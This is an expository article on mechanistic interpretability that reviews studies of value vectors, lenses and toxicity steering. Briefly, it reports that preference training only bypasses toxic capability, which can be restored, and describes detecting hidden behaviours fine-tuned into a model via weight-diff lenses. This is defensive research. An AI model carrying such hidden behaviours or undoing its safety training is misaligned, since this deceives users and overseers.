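Some neurons lower the leading token's probability without targeting a particular token. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons" in the last layer of several models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. These neurons have unusually long value vectors, but the vectors point in directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero, so they barely change the logits directly. They do make the final representation longer. Layer normalisation then divides it by a larger number, which moves the logits closer together and spreads the probabilities more evenly.

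To check this mechanism, the researchers fixed a neuron's coefficient at its average and measured how much the model's prediction error changed, both with normalisation working as usual and with its scale frozen. Freezing the scale made no significant difference for 100 random neurons in GPT-2, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the change in error, and in some cases most of it. One of these six neurons reduces overconfidence on repeated text. When the researchers kept its coefficient from rising above its earlier average during the second copy of a passage, the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, fell by up to 70%.

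The 2022 test would handle such neurons poorly. It ranks sub-updates by magnitude, so a long value vector can count as dominant even when we can learn almost nothing about its effect from its scores. Gurnee and colleagues found such a neuron in one of their 24-layer models. Its scores varied less across tokens than those of any other neuron in the model, yet it ranked 15th for weight size.

Stolfo and colleagues also found "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the log of the token's frequency. One such neuron in a Pythia model suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, which lowers the model's confidence. The rare-token vectors in the 2022 paper may do something similar, although nobody has shown that they belong to the same kind of neuron.

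### Switching on harmless concepts

Scores alone can't show what a value vector does when the model runs, so interventions are stronger evidence. Geva and colleagues reasoned that if the layers work by promotion, promoting harmless concepts should make toxic language less likely. They spent under five minutes picking ten value vectors from the 24-layer GPT-2 with top tokens such as "safe", "thank" and "peaceful". They then set the ten coefficients to 3 and had the model continue 1,225 prompts chosen because they tend to produce extremely toxic text. An automatic scorer rated the toxicity of the continuations. They also measured the model's perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts ordinary text better.

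| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 58.5% | 21.7 |
| Ten hand-picked vectors | 30.8% | 25.3 |
| Ten vectors with low automatic toxicity scores | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing (lowers words that a toxic prompt would favour) | 37.2% | 23.9 |
| Banned-word list | 46.9% | not reported |

The hand-picked vectors cut toxic continuations by 47%, while vectors chosen automatically, at random from those with non-toxic top tokens, cut them by 10%. So the content of the word lists matters, and activating ten arbitrary harmless neurons isn't enough. Part of the difference could come from general damage to the model, since the hand-picked vectors raised perplexity by 3.6, compared with 2.2 for self-debiasing.

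The experiment shows that promotion is one way to remove unwanted tokens. It doesn't show that the unmodified model removes them this way, because the researchers held the coefficients at a high value regardless of the text.

A second application used the dominant sub-updates to decide when WikiLM could stop computing early. The researchers sorted the value vectors into clusters and recorded which clusters were dominant at each layer when a prediction became final. On new text, the model stopped at a layer if its ten dominant clusters resembled those recorded at that layer. This rule skipped 20% of the layers on average and matched the full model's prediction 94.1% of the time. Classifiers trained on the representation or the layer's output skipped about 19% with 93% to 94% accuracy. The dominant sub-updates therefore carry information about whether a prediction is final. Unlike in the toxicity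 experiment, the researchers only observed the sub-updates here, so the result gives little evidence about what they cause.

### How preference training reduces toxicity

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked instead for value vectors that promote toxic words. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from GPT-2's last-layer representation, then searched the same 24-layer model for the value vectors closest to the classifier's direction. The top tokens of these vectors were mostly insults and swear words.

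Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer's representation lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the classifier's own direction lowered it to 0.245. Training the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected texts, lowered it to 0.208. The researchers set the strength of the subtractions to give about the same perplexity as DPO.

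DPO hardly changed the toxic value vectors (v_i in the logit formula). Every parameter in the trained model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. Instead, many small shifts across the layers moved the representation away from the regions that activate these vectors, so their coefficients (m_i) fell. Lee and colleagues concluded that the training bypasses the ability to produce toxic text without removing it, and they could restore the toxic behaviour with a simple change.

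However, lower coefficients on a few toxic vectors don't explain the whole effect. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) switched off the 500 most toxic value vectors. The toxicity score fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B, which they describe as consistent with earlier work on DPO by Mayne and colleagues (2024). The remaining vectors can add up to the same toxic direction. Vectors that look harmless can also contribute when their coefficients are negative. One such vector in Qwen3 has meaningless word fragments at the top of its ranking and swear words at the bottom.

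Duan and colleagues therefore removed directions instead of neurons. Their method, GLOSS, runs 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model and finds the main directions in which the feed-forward outputs differ. It keeps the directions whose vocabulary projections contain many words from a list of bad words, and combines them into one subspace shared by all layers. If P is the projection onto that subspace, each feed-forward output matrix W becomes

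W_clean = (I − P) W

After this, a feed-forward layer can no longer add anything along those directions, whatever its coefficients are. In Qwen3-8B, GLOSS cut the average toxicity score from 0.452 to 0.253 on one set of prompts and from 0.614 to 0.134 on another, while raising perplexity from 10.6 to 11.4. Removing a random subspace of the same size barely changed toxicity. These results support the idea that feed-forward layers promote toxic words, but through combinations of many neurons. Self-examination, a prompt-based defence, reduced toxicity about as much as GLOSS, to 0.243 and 0.142 on the same prompts, with almost no change in perplexity.

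### Steering a robot arm

Researchers have also used word lists to steer models that don't write text. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) worked with models that turn camera images and an instruction into "action tokens", which a robot converts into movements. They chose groups of value vectors whose top tokens related to ideas such as "fast" or "slow" and set those vectors' coefficients to a constant.

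In simulation, the "fast" groups produced movements 27.73% larger on average than the "slow" groups, but this doesn't show how far either intervention moved the robot from its normal behaviour. In tests with a physical arm, the researchers also included the unmodified model. The "low" vectors gave the lowest paths and the "slow" vectors the smallest steps, but "high" and "fast" made little difference. Random vectors also had little effect, and adding the descriptive word to the instruction worked less well than the vectors. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unmodified model's actions, and the researchers calculated how far it would have moved under each intervention.

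The effect also depended on depth. In simulation, "up" vectors in the early layers moved the arm by 0.007 on average, compared with 0.086 for those in the late layers. Häon and colleagues chose the vectors by the words associated with them. But the trained models output only action tokens, so a higher score for the word "slow" can't slow the arm by itself. The vectors must also change the scores of action tokens, either directly or through their effect on later layers.

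## When does reading weights through the vocabulary mislead?

The robot models are an extreme case of a general problem. The model applies its output matrix only to the final representation, but a vocabulary projection applies the same matrix to a value vector that may come from layer 5. Interpreting the result assumes that all layers share one basis, so that a direction written at layer 5 has the same meaning at the last layer.

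### What the projection leaves out

Part of the reading needs no such assumption. Layer normalisation aside, a sub-update from layer 5 still adds m (e_w · v) directly to the final logit of token w. The projection leaves out how later layers respond to the sub-update. For a small sub-update, a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian, J, approximates the whole effect on the final representation at that position. The change in the logit of w is then roughly

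m (e_w · J v) = m (e_w · v) + m (e_w · R v), where J = I + R

The identity matrix I stands for the direct route, and R for everything later layers do in response. Vocabulary projection sets R to zero.

Suppose a value vector gives "Paris" a static score of 0.5, the highest on its list. If later layers respond to the vector by lowering the score of "Paris" by 0.5, the vector has no net effect on that token. The depletion neurons that Gerstner and Schütze found in the last layers could cause such cancellation, because they detect a direction and add roughly its opposite. Later layers can also turn one concept into another, for example by detecting a "France" direction and writing "Paris".

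Showing that a vector's top tokens are coherent doesn't show that the vector affects the output through those tokens. The 2022 annotation experiment tested only coherence. The toxicity experiment is evidence about effects, but only for a few vectors that the researchers chose because of their top tokens.

### Models that the logit lens reads badly

GPT-2 is a favourable case for the shared-basis assumption. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but is unreliable on several other models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the input token rather than a plausible next token.

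The lens also systematically favoured some tokens. The researchers averaged its predictions over many positions and compared that average with the model's average output. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

Their correction, the tuned lens, learns a translation for each layer ℓ:

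TunedLens_ℓ(h) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ)

Here h is the token representation, A_ℓ is a square matrix that changes its coordinates, and b_ℓ is a constant vector that stands in for what later layers add on average. Training starts with A_ℓ as the identity and adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to bring the decoded prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction, while the model and its output matrix stay fixed. The learned translations greatly reduced the bias and improved the decoded predictions at every depth. A translation learned for one layer usually worked almost as well on nearby layers, which suggests that the coordinates change gradually.

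These results concern whole representations, but the same drift affects value vectors because they are expressed in their layer's coordinates. This fits Geva, Schuster and colleagues' suggestion that the lower layers of the Wikipedia model work in a different space.

### Writing away from the final prediction

Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, measured how closely each layer's output points toward the model's final prediction. The models were the same size and shape as the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers, and differed only in their random seeds. For each attention or feed-forward layer, Oskin passed the output through the final normalisation and the output matrix, then measured the angle between the resulting scores and the model's final logits. An angle of 0° means the two point the same way, and 90° means they are unrelated.

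In the five models that trained successfully, feed-forward outputs stayed at about 85° until the last four layers, then fell to about 55° by the top layer. Attention outputs stayed between 75° and 96° throughout. The final prediction moved permanently into first place at layer 9.2 on average, but at 39% of positions this happened only at the last layer.

Most feed-forward layers therefore do little to push directly toward the token the model finally predicts. Their value vectors may still have coherent word lists. Oskin compared whole-layer outputs, which were also hard to read in the 2022 experiment, with a single target. A value vector that promotes months could have a clear list and still be at nearly 90° to the final logits when the next word is "the".

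Two other results, both from Oskin, bear more directly on whether the middle layers share the output's basis. Oskin aligned two models trained from different seeds by their output directions. If the middle layers used the output's basis, the models' internal concept directions should also have matched, but they were about 90° apart, no closer than unrelated directions. Oskin also trained models with a fixed rotation inserted partway up the network, and 25 runs with 13 different rotations reached the same quality. These models closely resemble the hypothetical network that nostalgebraist described in 2020, which rotates its internal coordinates and still predicts equally well.

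Oskin argues that the middle layers avoid the output directions because attention averages information from several positions, and averaging information along those directions would blur together the predictions for different positions. Turning attention's value vectors 10° toward the output directions raised the prediction error 64 times as much as turning them 10° in a random direction. Without the averaging across positions, the difference almost disappeared. These models are small, and the explanation may not hold for larger ones.

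### Vectors that steer without readable tokens

A vector can also have a strong effect even when its word list is meaningless. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors. Adding one to the representation of a new prompt can make a model perform a task, such as giving a word's antonym, without examples. Nadaf computed each vector by taking the average representation after prompts with 15 worked examples and subtracting the average after prompts with none.

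The study covered 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Even function vectors that produced the right answer more than 90% of the time had incoherent top tokens. Nadaf interprets them as encoding an instruction to compute something rather than the answer. Such a vector must work mainly through later layers, whose effect a projection leaves out. Adding the vectors worked best between layers 2 and 8, while the answers were readable with the logit lens only around layers 28 to 32.

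Nadaf also applied the logit lens to the model's representations without the steering vector, to see whether the correct answer was already readable. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the lens didn't reveal the answer at any layer. In three, the lens revealed the answer but steering failed. Steering and decoding each counted as successful at only 10% accuracy, so steering was not strong in all 10 cases.

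Nadaf's version of the tuned lens closed only one of 14 such gaps. However, it could only rescale and shift each coordinate separately, so it would have missed any information that was rotated. A small neural network trained as a decoder recovered the answer in five of the 10 cases.

Function vectors come from whole representations, so these results don't show how many value vectors behave this way. Given them, though, an unreadable list is poor evidence that a vector is unimportant.

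### The Jacobian lens

A newer method tries to include the response of later layers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They measured how a tiny change to the representation at layer ℓ and position t changes the final representation at that position and at every later one. They then averaged these effects:

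J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

Averaging over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text produces one matrix, J_ℓ, for each layer ℓ. To read a representation h, the lens computes J_ℓ h, normalises it, and multiplies it by the output matrix. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity gives the logit lens.

The tuned lens also uses one matrix per layer, but it is fitted to what usually accompanies a representation, whereas the Jacobian measures the effect of changing the representation. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside review that Anthropic requested, illustrates the difference with the concept "basketball". A fitted map picks up whatever the model tends to compute later when that concept is active. A tiny change to the representation leaves little room for this later computation, so the Jacobian stays closer to what the representation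 contains now.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens showed intermediate steps that never appeared in the text. On one two-step reasoning question, it showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only word fragments in the lower ones, and the tuned lens showed "red" without first showing the earlier steps. The researchers compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The Jacobian lens did best on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's directions from the representation changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions.

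Even this lens gave mostly noise in the first third of the model. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) attributes this partly to curvature, meaning that a single straight-line approximation can't capture how the later layers respond. The tuned lens doesn't solve the problem either. In the early layers of Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that its matrix A_ℓ was close to the identity and that its advantage came from the constant b_ℓ, which is the same for every input. Translating an early value vector with A_ℓ would therefore barely change its word list.

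In the outside review, the author reports replicating the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. An independent test on the two smallest GPT-2 models, which compared how highly each lens ranked the token the model would predict next, got a very different result. The Jacobian lens ranked that token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger. At the remaining layer, it did better by a single place, 221 against 220.

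This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also found the Jacobian lens the worst of the three at predicting the next token. They accept this because the lens is meant to show intermediate concepts. But in the GPT-2 test, the lens also did worse on tokens up to five positions ahead, where its averaging over later positions should have helped. The test didn't look for known intermediate concepts, so whether the lens finds them in GPT-2 is still unknown.

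### Applying it to value vectors

For a value vector, the calculation would simply replace e_w · v with e_w · J_ℓ v. No published study appears to have done this for single value vectors. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared neurons' output weights with the lens's directions, but they did so to measure how strongly the two connect, not to translate the weights into words. They found that the next feed-forward layer amplified the lens's directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, but amplified the output directions of single neurons no more than random ones. A typical value vector on its own may therefore produce little response in the next layer.

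The researchers decoded the directions that sparse autoencoder features write, and most gave no clear word list. For example, one feature tracked the first digit of a page range in academic citations, but its top tokens had nothing to do with page numbers. After they excluded features that mainly prompt the next token, at most about 15% had sharply peaked lists at any layer. So a better lens may still leave many value vectors unreadable, because some of what a model represents has no one-word name.

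Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) report the closest test on weights in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to have hidden behaviours, subtracted the original weights from the new ones, and extracted the main directions that the change writes into the representation. They then checked how high a word naming the hidden behaviour ranked under different lenses.

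The Jacobian lens improved the word's median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely improved the rank when all layers were combined, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many of them. A refined version, which averages the Jacobian separately over groups of similar representations and gives less weight to noisy groups, beat the logit lens in all 12. This suggests that correcting for later layers can help with weights as well as representations, but the directions tested summarise changes to whole layers, so the result may not apply to single value vectors. A neuron is also active only on certain texts, where later layers may respond differently from their average on ordinary text.

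### Layer normalisation

Even the direct route isn't quite as simple as e_w · v. Before applying the output matrix, GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the representation's entries, divides by their standard deviation s(x), multiplies each entry by a learned number, and adds a constant. The logit of w becomes

(e′_w · x) / s(x) + c_w

Here e′_w is the token's row of the output matrix, with each entry multiplied by the matching learned number and the row's mean then subtracted, and c_w is a constant for that token. The more accurate static score is therefore e′_w · v. The learned numbers can change the order of the list because they give some coordinates more weight than others. Dividing by s(x) scales every token's score equally, so it leaves the order unchanged. But a sub-update also changes s(x), which is how Stolfo and colleagues' entropy neurons have most of their effect.

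Geva and colleagues found a 64.5% overlap between top-30 lists with and without normalisation, so about 19 tokens stay and 11 change. A broad theme will usually survive that, but a particular token may not. e′_w is therefore better for checking whether a vector promotes a specific word, and it takes almost no extra compute.

### Negative coefficients

A negative coefficient, which reverses what a value vector promotes, is never large in GPT-2 but can be in a gated layer. With the SwiGLU design, the coefficient is

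m = SiLU(k · x) (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + exp(−z))

The vectors k and u are separate sets of input weights. SiLU has the same sign as its input and never falls below about −0.28, but u · x can take any value, positive or negative. The table shows four cases for one neuron.

| k · x | u · x | SiLU(k · x) | Coefficient | Which end of the list gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.3 | Top |
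| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.3 | Bottom |
| −1 | 3 | −0.27 | −0.8 | Bottom |
| −1 | −3 | −0.27 | 0.8 | Top |

In the upper two rows, the same value vector has equal and opposite effects. The lowest-scoring tokens therefore matter as much as the highest-scoring ones, and only running the model on text shows which end the vector promotes. Inspecting only the top 30 tokens, as the 2022 annotators did, would miss a concept at the bottom, such as the swear words in Duan and colleagues' Qwen3 example.

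### What projection is good for

Despite these problems, the plain projection remains useful. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues say that the logit lens captures much of what their own method finds, though less reliably in earlier layers. All the lenses they compared converge in the last few layers, where little of the network remains to change a vector's effect. The outside review adds that a Jacobian lens restricted to the current position does only slightly better than the logit lens on the paper's benchmarks, so most of the measured gain comes from counting effects on later positions. For a value vector, this would mean that the projection's largest omission is often the vector's influence on later words through attention.

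Dar, Geva and colleagues (2023) extended projection beyond feed-forward layers to attention weights in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*. An attention head has one matrix that turns what it reads at another position into what it writes at the current one. Multiplying this matrix by vocabulary matrices on both sides gives a score for every pair of tokens, which indicates how strongly reading one token promotes the other. This requires the shared-basis assumption twice, for what the head reads and for what it writes.

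Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, found that neuron descriptions combining vocabulary projections with the texts that activate the neuron were better than descriptions from either source alone. The texts show what triggers the neuron, while the projection of its value vector shows what the neuron adds to the logits once it is active. Neither can be inferred reliably from the other. Nadaf cites work by Arad and colleagues reporting that the sparse autoencoder features that describe the input well are rarely the ones that steer the output well.
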